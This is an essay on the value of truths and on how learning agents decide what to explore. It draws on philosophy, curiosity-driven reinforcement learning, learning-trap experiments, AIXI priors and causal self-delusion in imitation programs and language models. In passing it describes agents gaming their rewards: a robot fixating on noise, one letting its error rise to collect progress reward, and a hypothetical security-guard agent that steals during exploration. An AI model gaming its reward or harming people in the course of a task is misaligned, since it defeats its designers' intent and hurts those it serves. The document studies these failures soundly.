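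Even if people want some truths for their own sake, that doesn't make every truth worth having. Someone who spent an evening counting blades of grass would gain an accurate belief that few other people would want.

### Do some truths contain more truth than others?

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, imagines a truth behind each of two doors. One is that a certain grain of sand lies so many millimetres from another. The other is that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Any inquirer would choose the truth about stars. Since there is one truth behind each door, many philosophers conclude that inquiry aims at something besides truth, such as importance.

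Treanor thinks they have miscounted. An inquirer would also rather learn that Affan has a daughter and a son than just that he has a daughter, but only because the longer sentence contains more truth. The word "and" makes this easy to see, but a sentence can combine truths without it. Bertrand Russell remarked that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor says that counting sentences is a poor way to measure truth, because sentences vary so much in how much truth they contain. So people who choose the stars may simply want more truth.

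A learner could use this answer only if there were a way to measure amounts of truth. Treanor, in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, rejects the obvious measures. An encyclopedia contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about a ruined castle, but counting sentences can't explain why, because someone could rewrite the encyclopedia as one enormous sentence. Counting the simplest possible facts wouldn't work either, even if such facts exist, because the pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopedia does, yet each leaves out infinitely many truths, presumably of the same order of infinity. Counting the abilities a reader gains doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to count abilities. Treanor offers no measure of his own.

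His argument therefore shows that someone who cares only about truth could still prefer stars to sand, but it doesn't help anyone choose between less obvious cases. Quantity is also a problem, because if every phone number contains a little truth, a thick enough directory should contain more truth than a sentence of astronomy does. A defender could reply that a general truth about stars covers more cases than any directory, but we can't check this without a way to measure how much each covers.

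### Interests and understanding

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher asks whether the sciences have a single definite aim. He goes on to argue that whether a truth counts as significant depends on people's interests, which could have been different.

*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008) illustrates Kitcher's view with research on syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium responsible, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season. They cared about this because it might reveal the cause, and about the cause because it might lead to a treatment. Kitcher draws such connections as a "significance graph", in which arrows run from questions people already care about to the questions that inherit their significance. After researchers found the bacterium, the arrows leading to the question about seasons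 disappeared, and the question stopped being significant even though its answer was still true.

Some of these chains start from practical aims such as health. Others, according to Kitcher, start from questions that people simply find interesting, such as how living things grow or what is out there in the night sky. He doesn't think there is a deeper source of significance, and Magnus explains why it is hard to find one. If a truth were significant whenever it helped people discover other truths, then a fact that helps someone catalogue trivia would be significant too. We could require the other truths to be significant themselves, but then we would have to say what makes them so.

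Grimm asks why some questions make us curious and others don't. He imagines a library desk with 53 specks of dust and a sheet of paper face down on it. Most people would turn over the paper, but nobody would count the specks. If curiosity were a desire for truth in general, people would want to count the specks as much as they want to see what is on the paper.

Grimm suggests that purely intellectual curiosity comes from puzzlement, when we see that things could have been otherwise and want to know why they are as they are. Someone who asks why the tide is high now, when it was low this morning, wants to understand what makes the difference. Grimm distinguishes this from curiosity about other people's doings, which he traces to practical concerns. Curiosity about the sheet of paper may be of this second kind.

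The form of the question probably doesn't determine whether its answer is worth having, since we can also ask why there are 53 specks rather than 54. Grimm himself quotes William Alston's observation that we can seek an explanation of anything. Grimm could reply that the number of specks doesn't puzzle anyone, but then the value of an answer depends on what people happen to find puzzling, which is close to Kitcher's view.

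### A fact that proved useful later

We can test these accounts on research that seemed to have no use at first. Kitcher mentions breeding experiments on fruit flies, which eventually led to medical genetics, and abstract work on computation, which led to the word processor and the internet. He attributes these examples to the "scientific faithful", his name for people who argue that fundamental research proves useful in the long run.

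On Treanor's view, the fruit-fly results contained as much truth on the day of the experiment as when doctors began to use them. That would explain why they were worth having from the start if they contained a lot of truth, but nobody can measure how much they contained. On Kitcher's view, the results were significant at first because people were curious about inheritance, and became more so when doctors found a use for them. But his account gives no reason to collect facts that interest nobody before someone needs them, because until then they have no significance.

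Explanations are the best truths to learn when you don't know what you will need, because they often apply to cases that nobody had in mind when looking for them. A breeder who finds out why some flies have white eyes and others red learns about a mechanism that also works in other animals, while counting the flies in a jar would teach her only about that jar.

We can't conclude from these examples that research without an obvious use usually turns out to be useful, because people remember the projects that did. We would need to know how many similar projects led nowhere. Kitcher thinks that basic biology may bring major medical breakthroughs decades from now, but that it would be unwise to stake everything on this.

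### Rewarding a machine for learning

Someone who builds a curious machine has to express the value of learning as a number. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) points out that reinforcement learning researchers have mostly treated exploration as a way to find external rewards, while psychologists regard learning itself as the main motive for exploring. A builder can reward learning directly by using prediction error, learning progress or information gain as the reward.

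Bliek (2013), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, considers a robot that predicts its next sensor readings from its present ones and the movement it is about to make. If it has p sensors, its prediction error is

e = (1/p) × Σ (predicted reading − actual reading)².

A robot rewarded for error will go where it predicts badly, on the assumption that it has most to learn there. A robot rewarded for learning progress instead receives

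LP = average error a little earlier − average error now.

Suppose the robot can watch any of three screens, whose pixels are each either black (0) or white (1).

| Screen | Error earlier | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture it already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pattern it is learning | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

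On the noisy screen, each pixel is equally likely to be black or white in every frame. The best prediction for each is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot watches. If the robot is rewarded for error, it will watch the noise forever, because its error on any other screen drops below 0.25 once it begins to learn that screen. Rewarding it for progress instead will make it turn to the pattern.

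Bliek compared these rewards in a simulation where a camera of 32 by 32 pixels moved over a larger still picture for 5,000 steps. The camera mostly stayed in place when the program was rewarded for low error. It explored much of the picture when the reward was for high error or for progress, and rewarding progress led to the lower final error. The picture had no unlearnable parts, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the noise problem. It shows only that seeking error can work when everything can be learned. Bliek also warns that a robot rewarded for progress may alternate between easy and hard situations, letting its error rise so that it can fall again.

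### Information gain from a coin

Active inference rewards an agent for information gain, which is how far its beliefs move. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new × log₂(new/old),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and the answer is in bits. Before it acts, the agent can average this over the observations it might make.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you toss it once. You have a 0.25 chance of tails, which would prove that the coin is fair, for a gain of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Heads has a probability of 0.75 and would raise the probability of "two-headed" from 1/2 to 2/3, for a gain of

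(2/3) × log₂(4/3) + (1/3) × log₂(2/3) = 0.08 bits.

The expected gain is (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.08) = 0.31 bits. If the coin lands tails, you know that it is fair, so you gain nothing more by tossing it again, even though you still can't predict the results.

A coin that might have any bias takes longer to learn about. Little and Sommer's agents estimate chances like this by counting. If an agent starts with no preference, its estimated chance of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), and the gain from a toss is how far it moves this estimate. If half the tosses so far have landed heads, the gain from the next toss is as follows:

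| Tosses so far | Expected squared error | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.00007 |

An agent could treat a noisy screen with 1,024 pixels as 1,024 of these coins. The first frame would provide about 84 bits of information, but after 100 frames, the next one would provide only about 0.07 bits. That is less than one toss of an untried coin would provide, so an agent rewarded for information gain would leave the screen and toss the coin.

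The agent can look away only because it allows for the possibility that the pixels are random. An agent that considered only worlds without chance would expect each new pixel to rule out about half the patterns that still fit, so it would gain about 1 bit from every pixel in every frame and never look away.

Little and Sommer tested agents that planned their movements to gain information in several kinds of simulated world, including mazes. These agents learned more efficiently than agents using earlier methods, and what they learned also made them better at navigating and gathering rewards.

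Information gain solves the noise problem but not the problem of trivial truths. Suppose the forager thinks 64 different gill counts are equally likely for her mushroom. Counting the gills would give her 6 bits. Identifying the mushroom as nourishing, useless or deadly would give her only 1.49 bits on average, although the identification is worth 4 units to her and the gill count is worth nothing.

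### Beliefs that go out of date

An agent in a changing world also has to decide which old beliefs to check. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, propose a rule for agents built on language models. The agent keeps two running totals for each proposition, α for supporting evidence and β for contrary evidence. When a new piece of evidence y comes in (1 if it supports the proposition, 0 if it doesn't), the agent updates them to

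α = γ × old α + y
β = γ × old β + (1 − y).

The forgetting factor γ is slightly less than 1, so old evidence gradually fades. If it is 0.99, the two totals together level off at 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the agent never becomes completely sure of anything. It measures its uncertainty by the variance

αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

and looks for evidence on the propositions where this is highest, for example by posting an answer on a public forum and reading the replies. In simulations where some propositions came up much more often than others, this rule did significantly better than choosing propositions at random and could still adapt when the facts changed. Random choice is a weak rival, though, so the result doesn't show how the rule compares with other ways of deciding what to check.

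Forgetting also brings back a mild form of the noise problem. With 100 pieces of evidence, the variance is about 0.0025 for a proposition supported half the time and about 0.0005 for one supported 95% of the time. The agent will keep returning to the evenly split proposition even if the split is due to chance and never changes. Feedback from a forum has another weakness, because an agent that posts its answer may persuade the people who reply and then count their agreement as evidence.

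### Learning only what bears on choice

Another approach is to leave out whatever makes no difference to what the agent should do. In 2020 the computer scientist Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed the value equivalence principle for agents that plan with a model of the world. The principle compares models by the values they give to policies. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the value of following a policy for one step from state s is

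Σ (chance of taking action a) × [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ given s, a) × v(s′)],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over possible next states s′. Here r is the immediate reward and v is the value of ending up in s′. Two models are value equivalent if this number is the same under both, in every state, for every policy and every v in a chosen set.

A value-equivalent model can omit irrelevant details, such as the number of gills or the noise on a screen. It can also merge possibilities. Suppose the forager can have mushrooms identified for free and will eat only nourishing ones. Under her full model, which separates nourishing, useless and deadly mushrooms, this policy is worth 24 units. Under a model with only "nourishing" and "not food", it is worth (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 20), which is also 24, so she doesn't need to distinguish useless mushrooms from deadly ones to evaluate this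 policy.

Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy treat deciding what to learn as a trade-off between how much information an agent acquires and how far its choices fall short of the best ones. They use rate-distortion theory, the mathematics engineers use to decide how much detail a compressed recording can lose. To choose perfectly, the forager only needs to know whether the mushroom is nourishing, which takes 0.72 bits on average instead of 1.49. If she can accept an expected loss of 4 units, she can always eat the familiar food without learning anything.

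A model that leaves out this detail may be inadequate if the agent's goals change. Suppose rats get into the forager's stores, and she wants to use deadly mushrooms as bait. For years she has recorded patches only as "nourishing" or "not food". By her original credences, a "not food" patch has a 3 in 8 chance of being deadly, but she can't tell from her records which ones are, so she would have to have them all identified again. She could have avoided this by requiring her model to be right for more goals, but she might have had to keep more detail for each goal she added. If the model has to be right for every possible policy and every possible v, it must be completely accurate.

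### Harm done while learning

None of these measures counts the harm an agent does to itself or anything else while it learns. Information gain and Blackwell's order both rank tasting the mushroom equally with having it identified safely. If the mushroom turns out to be deadly, she gains log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit if it turns out to be useless, so a reward for information gain is higher for the deadly result. A reward for prediction error is also higher for that result, because she thought it less likely. Learning progress depends only on how much her errors shrink, and value equivalence specifies which facts her model must include but not what she might lose by learning them.

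The philosophical accounts also leave out harm, because they concern what a truth is worth once someone has it. Kitcher notes that the search for significant truths can conflict with other values. In his example, scientists could learn a great deal about nature and nurture by breeding genetically uniform lines of children and raising them in controlled environments, but doing so would be monstrous.

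Little and Sommer tested their agents in three kinds of world. In at least one kind, they replaced any generated world where an agent could get permanently stuck, so the agents could ignore lasting damage there.

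## Why do some false beliefs survive the agent's own experience?

Most agents mainly act on what they already believe, so their beliefs determine which mistakes they discover. If the forager wrongly thinks a root is good to eat, she will discover her mistake when she eats it, but if she wrongly thinks it is bad, she will leave it alone, and nothing she experiences afterwards will correct her. An agent that is rewarded for information is an exception, because it will look for its own mistakes.

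### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that any learner that repeats what has gone well will become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are, which are often the risky and unfamiliar ones. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They offer it as another explanation for caution in individuals and organizations, which people often attribute to character or culture.

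The effect can be large. Suppose a meal of the root is worth 3 units half the time and nothing otherwise, so that it averages 1.5, while the familiar food is always worth 1. The forager tries the root once and keeps eating it unless the average of her root meals falls below 1. A bad first meal makes her stop. After a good one she is 2 units ahead of the familiar food, and each bad meal costs her 1 unit of that lead, so she stops only if she loses 3 units overall. If q is the chance that she ever falls 1 unit below where she started, then

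q = 1/2 + q³/2,

which gives q = 0.62. About 62% of such foragers will therefore give up the better food for good.

Suppose the root is worth 3 units only a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.75. By the same kind of calculation, every forager will eventually stop eating it. So the only false belief that lasts in the long run is that the good root is not worth eating, and most foragers end up holding it.

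The forager could protect herself by eating ten meals of any new root before judging it. She would then have only a 24% chance of ever giving up the good root, but she would lose an average of 2.5 units over ten meals of the bad one. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a learner keeps sampling an option it thinks is inferior, but takes fewer samples of it. Suppose the forager eats the good root three more times after a good first meal but only once more after a bad one. Her final estimate will average 1.875 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, or 1.31 overall. This is below the true value of 1.5 because a bad first meal makes up half of her evidence, while a good one makes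 up only a quarter.

### The bean experiments

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, looked for this asymmetry in a computer game about surviving on a planet of beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating one raised or lowered the player's energy by 10 units, and players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. In the first experiment, 88 students were shown 36 beans three times each, then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had already seen, but only 61% of the good ones.

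To test whether bad experiences are simply more memorable, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students, in which the game told some players what a bean would have done if they had taken it. For those players, the gap between good and bad beans disappeared. If bad outcomes were more memorable, the gap should have remained, since these players saw plenty of bad outcomes too. The results were the same whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losing them.

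Another experiment varied the stakes. One group of players gained 10 points for taking a good bean and lost 2 for taking a bad one, while a second group gained 2 and lost 10. The first group took 73% of the beans they were offered and the second took 63%. The second group also had a larger gap between what they learned about bad beans and what they learned about good ones. Their caution was reasonable, because a player thinking only about the current bean should have been more than five-sixths sure that it was good before taking it, compared with one-sixth in the first group.

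The most direct test used false rumours. Each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. Each kind of note was true for some players and false for others. Players falsely told that the beans were good avoided them, by the fourth encounter, as often as players who had been told the truth. Players falsely told that the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them, and in the final test they did far worse on these beans than any other group. But the rumour had to be convincing. In an earlier version with a milder note and no second player to confirm it, the rumour affected only the players who acted on it at the start.

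In a related project, some of the same researchers trained a small neural network to classify the same 36 beans. It made no errors when it got feedback on every bean, but when it got feedback only on the beans it chose to "eat", it recognized nearly all the bad beans and only 70% of the good ones. Nobody had programmed it to give more weight to bad outcomes, so the missing feedback was enough to produce the gap.

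Missing feedback explains only part of the players' pessimism. They also tended to classify a new bean as bad when it was equally similar to good and bad ones they knew, even after getting feedback on every bean. The network had no such tendency beyond what its missing feedback would explain. Fazio and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to something good.

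### Learning traps

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. A person can leave a learning trap at any time by trying what she has been avoiding, which is not true of a trap like the deadly mushroom.

In Rich and Gureckis's experiment, players see cartoon bees that vary in their legs, wings and body pattern. A bee is dangerous only if it has two particular features together, such as two legs and a dotted body. A player who has been stung may attend only to the body pattern and decide that all dotted bees are dangerous. She will then avoid the harmless dotted bees with six legs, which are the only ones that could show her the mistake. When players got feedback only on the bees they approached, fewer than a quarter learned the full rule, and most relied on a single feature. Rich and Gureckis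 tried several remedies they expected to help, but people still made this mistake.

A newer study, *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker version of the effect when 456 people played a similar game online. Approaching a safe bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one cost 3, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. After 96 bees with feedback, the players judged 16 more without it. The table leaves out two of the groups that got feedback on every bee.

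| Feedback | Order of the first 24 bees | Used the full rule at the end | Used one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Only on bees approached | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only on bees approached | Early losses that a single feature seemed to predict | 40% | 43% |
| Only on bees approached | Every safe kind before the first dangerous one | 54% | 29% |

The remaining players followed neither rule consistently. An unlucky start doubled the share of players who relied on one feature. Liu and colleagues designed the order in the bottom row to prevent the trap, but 29% of players still relied on one feature, which was no improvement on the random order.

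A player in this trap has little reason to suspect that her belief is false. In a typical round of 16 bees, she avoids all four dangerous ones, earns 8 points from the safe bees she approaches, and loses none. She could have earned 12 points by approaching every safe bee, but the game doesn't show her the 4 points she missed.

Children may be less prone to such traps. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the environment's true structure better, although they risked losing rewards by exploring.

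### When everyone's beliefs fit what they see

False beliefs of this kind can also concern other people. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each person does what is best given her beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Her beliefs about what others would do in situations that never arise may still be false.

Suppose an employee gains 2 units if she asks for a raise and gets it, and loses 1 unit if she asks and is refused. She thinks her boss is 90% likely to refuse. Given that belief, the expected value of asking is (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 1) = −0.7, so she never asks. In fact, her boss would agree at once, because he would rather pay her more than risk losing her, but he sees no reason to offer. They could work together for thirty years without either of them seeing anything they didn't expect.

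Game theorists more often use the Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is the best response to what the others would actually do. The employee and her boss are not in a Nash equilibrium, because she would do better by asking. To reach one through experience, she would have to ask even though she now believes that asking is a mistake.

### A perfect reasoner can stop too soon

The bean players and the forager with her running average use crude methods. An ideal reasoner often does better because it considers what it could learn from a test. But Denrell also finds a version of the bias in Bayesian learners, most of whom underestimate the option they are judging. Even an ideal Bayesian agent can have good reasons to stop testing an option and still be wrong about it forever.

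Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which we can picture as buttons. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays nothing until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it never pays at all. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "never" and

1 / [2(i + 1)(i + 2)]

to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and less for each later step. It values each reward at 0.9 times the one before. The totals below are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5.

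If the agent always presses A, it gets 0.5. Suppose it presses B once at step 0. With probability 1/4, B already works, and the agent presses it forever for a value of 1. Otherwise it loses one reward and goes back to A, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of this plan is

(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.45) = 0.5875,

which is better than 0.5, so the agent should do at least some testing early on.

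Now suppose it presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total probability of only 1/204 at the outset, compared with 1/2 for "never", so by Bayes' rule the chance that B will ever work is now 1/103. Even if B were sure to be working by the next test in all the cases where it ever works, another test would be worth at most

(1/103 × 1) + (102/103 × 0.45) = 0.455.

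That is less than 0.5, so the agent should press A from then on. This doesn't change with time, because pressing A gives it no information about B.

The agent can reach this point before step 100. After a failure at step t, the chance that B will ever work is 1/(t + 3), and another test can be worthwhile only if that chance is above 1/11. The agent will therefore stop after a failure at step 8 or later. For an agent that cared more about the future, valuing a reward at 0.99 times the same reward one step earlier, the threshold would be 1/101, so it would stop after a failure at step 98 or later.

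If B does start to work at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its existence. It has made no error in reasoning, and by its own credences it was very unlikely to lose anything by stopping. Testing B also carries little risk, since a failed test loses only half a unit. The agent stops because it expects too little from any further test, so it never gets the evidence that would change its mind.

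### Starting credences that prevent the first test

In the button example, the agent's starting credences favour an early test. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that other starting credences can keep even an ideal agent from starting to test its beliefs. They studied AIXI, the idealized agent on which Ring and Orseau based their four delusion-box agents. AIXI gives a higher starting probability to environments that shorter computer programs can produce, but a program's length depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, there is a language that makes AIXI assign a high probability to "hell", an environment where it never gets reward again once it departs from that policy. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so.

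Let h be the agent's credence that departing from its current policy leads to hell, and let v be the average reward it expects from carrying on, where the maximum is 1. Departing is worth at most 1 − h, so the agent will carry on whenever v is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.99, it will keep following any policy that it expects to yield more than 0.01.

Experience won't lower h, because as long as the agent obeys the policy, it observes exactly what it would if hell did not exist. This is so even though AIXI gives some probability to every possible environment, including the true one.

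A designer who wants to avoid such a language needs some reason to call one set of starting credences sensible and another paranoid. The agent's own experience of obeying the policy can't provide that reason, just as two foragers who never eat a mushroom can't tell from their own records which of them is right about it. They would need other evidence, such as records of what happened to people who did eat it.

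### The five-dollar bill

An agent can be wrong about an action even when it knows everything about its situation. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. The difficulty is that the agent knows its own program. If it can work out that it will take the $5, it has to ask what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

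The usual formula for the probability of a result given an action divides the probability of both together by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that relies on logical proof instead. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument that this agent will take the $5 goes as follows.

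1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
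5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P.

P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5. More thought won't help, since the proof is valid. P is true only because the agent acts on it, like the belief of the man who throws away his toothbrush.

The result depends on details of the program. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about its options, then takes the option that looks better, will take the $10 in this simple case. But it can make the same mistake if the environment is harder to predict, because the misleading proof stays short while the straightforward one gets longer.

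Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left-hand path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it therefore assumes its circuits are damaged and expects a disaster, so it goes left. Its estimate may be correct for the rare occasions when it would go right, but it isn't evidence of what would happen to a healthy robot on that path.

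Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent that is part of the world should reason about actions it won't take. They don't expect real machines to leave $10 bills on the table. People seem to have no trouble reasoning about actions they won't take. A person who knows she will take the $10 can still see that she would get only $5 by taking the other bill.

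### Acting at random, and what it can't teach

The usual way to correct all these false beliefs is to make the agent occasionally try something else. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what looks best. A forager who had given up the good root but still ate it on one randomly chosen day in twenty would eventually learn its worth. An agent that pressed button B on one step in twenty would find out if B began to work, but would lose 5% of its reward for as long as B didn't work.

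The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and not apply what it learns there to its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Under this rule, the robot would sometimes go right with its circuits intact.

To limit the losses from exploring, a designer might let the agent explore less as it gets older, for example with probability 1/t at step t. But Cohen and colleagues point out that it may then miss rare opportunities. Suppose an action has an unusual effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so even if it runs forever, there is about a 29% chance that it explores at none of them. A slower decline would catch these opportunities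 but could miss rarer ones. If the rate never declines, the agent will keep trying everything, which is dangerous if some of the mushrooms are deadly.

Even harmless exploration can teach the wrong lesson, because doing something unpredictably may have a different result from doing it as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Everyone in this world sometimes explores at random, so the interviewer may overlook or be unable to predict a theft that comes from exploration.

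Suppose a shift pays 10 units and the agent could steal something worth another 20. An honest agent that explores on one shift in a thousand will get the job, and on the shifts when it steals, it will earn 30 units instead of 10. In its records, stealing will earn three times as much as honesty. If it then adopts stealing as its normal policy, the next interviewer will see this in its program and reject it, so it will earn nothing.

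The agent recorded its thefts accurately, and more of the same exploration would only make it more confident that stealing pays. To learn from its own experience what happens to a guard who steals habitually, it would have to steal habitually itself.

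## What can an agent learn about an action without taking it?

An agent can often learn about an action without taking it. It can watch someone else take the action, study old records, look for cases where chance decided who took it, or try it in a simulation. For example, an agent applying to be a guard could learn what happens to habitual thieves by finding out how other applicants who steal habitually fared at their interviews. What the agent learns is useful only if it also holds when the agent takes the action for real.

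### Seeing and doing

Suppose a wood contains all three of the forager's kinds of mushroom, and a fifth of them are nourishing. She can't tell the kinds apart, but an old villager can, and he eats only the nourishing ones. If she sees him eat a mushroom, she can be sure that it was nourishing. If she picks one at random and eats it herself, the chance that it is nourishing is 0.2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two cases apart:

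P(nourishing given eaten) = 1
P(nourishing given do(eaten)) = 0.2.

The first is the probability for someone who sees that the action happened, and the second is the probability for someone who makes it happen.

Pearl represents causes as arrows in a diagram. As *Towards a Scientific Method for Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains, "do" sets the action to a fixed value and cuts every arrow that leads into it. The villager examines each mushroom before choosing, so an arrow runs from the mushroom's kind to his choice, which is therefore evidence of the kind. The forager picks at random, so that arrow is missing and her choice gives no information about the kind. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) applies this distinction between seeing and doing to learning machines. An agent that watches another agent is seeing, but a question about what would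 follow from its own actions is about doing.

### Treating your own choice as evidence

A program that learns by imitation can confuse what it learns from watching an action with what it would learn from taking it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program trained on records of the expert learns that he opens each box half the time, and that the box he opens always contains the prize.

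Those are good predictions about the expert. But suppose the program now has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, since its model gives each an even chance. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked, though the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They propose that the program treat its own past actions as interventions, so that it learns from what happens after an action but not from the fact that it chose that action.

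Self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. Their longer example is a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitating program begins with a credence of 0.2 that arm 3 is the best, pulls it, and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, its new credence is

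(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / [(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75)] = 0.33.

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out, which leaves

(0.2 × 0.25) / [(0.2 × 0.25) + (0.8 × 0.75)] = 0.08.

A losing pull has made the self-deluded program more confident in arm 3. The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Of the programs that counted their choices as evidence, one pulled arm 3 nineteen times and another mostly pulled arm 2. All three programs that treated their choices as interventions pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. These six runs are only an illustration, but their results agree with the calculation.

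The remedy requires the program to know what causes what. If someone put the prize into whichever box the program opened, the program's choice would determine where the prize was. Bob's case at the chasm is similar, because his confidence changes his chance of getting across. The example doesn't refute evidential decision theory, because nothing links a random pick to the prize, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor links the agent's choice to what is in the box.

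Language models can make the same mistake, because they generate words and then use those words to predict what comes next. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food program that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, hears from the customer that the menu has tacos instead, and later goes back to cheeseburgers. The mistake has little effect when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear. If a model's own output ends up in its training data, training will confirm its biases.

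An expert can train a program out of this by watching it act and showing what he would have done in each situation it gets into, but he has to be present. Ortega and colleagues had no general solution for cases where the program has only old records and the expert relied on something that isn't in them.

### Using the records of an old policy

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. Suppose the forager preserves fish every day, either by smoking it (method A) or by drying it outdoors (method B). Half of all days are dry. She has used B on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. B works 90% of the time on dry days and 30% of the time on wet ones, and she wants to know how often it would work if she used it every day.

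B worked on 78% of the days she used it, but she mostly used it in good weather. If she used it every day, it would work (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 60% of the time.

She can get the right figure from her records by importance weighting. She multiplies each recorded result by how much more likely the new policy was to take that action than the old one:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ result × [P_new(action given situation) / P_old(action given situation)].

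The sum runs over all n days, and a result is 1 if the fish kept and 0 if it spoiled. Days when she smoked the fish get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never do that, but they still count towards n. For 1,000 days, the sum is as follows:

| Weather | Days | Days with B | Successes with B | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 500 | 400 | 360 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 450 |
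| Wet | 500 | 100 | 30 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 390 | | 600 |

The raw rate is 390/500, or 78%, and the weighted estimate is 600/1,000, or 60%. She seldom dried fish in the rain, so each rainy day when she did counts as five in the weighted estimate.

The method can't make up for actions she never tried. If she had used B on every dry day and never on a wet one, her estimate would be 45%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if drying fish in the rain never works, to 95%, if it always does. She has no records to weight for a mushroom she has never eaten.

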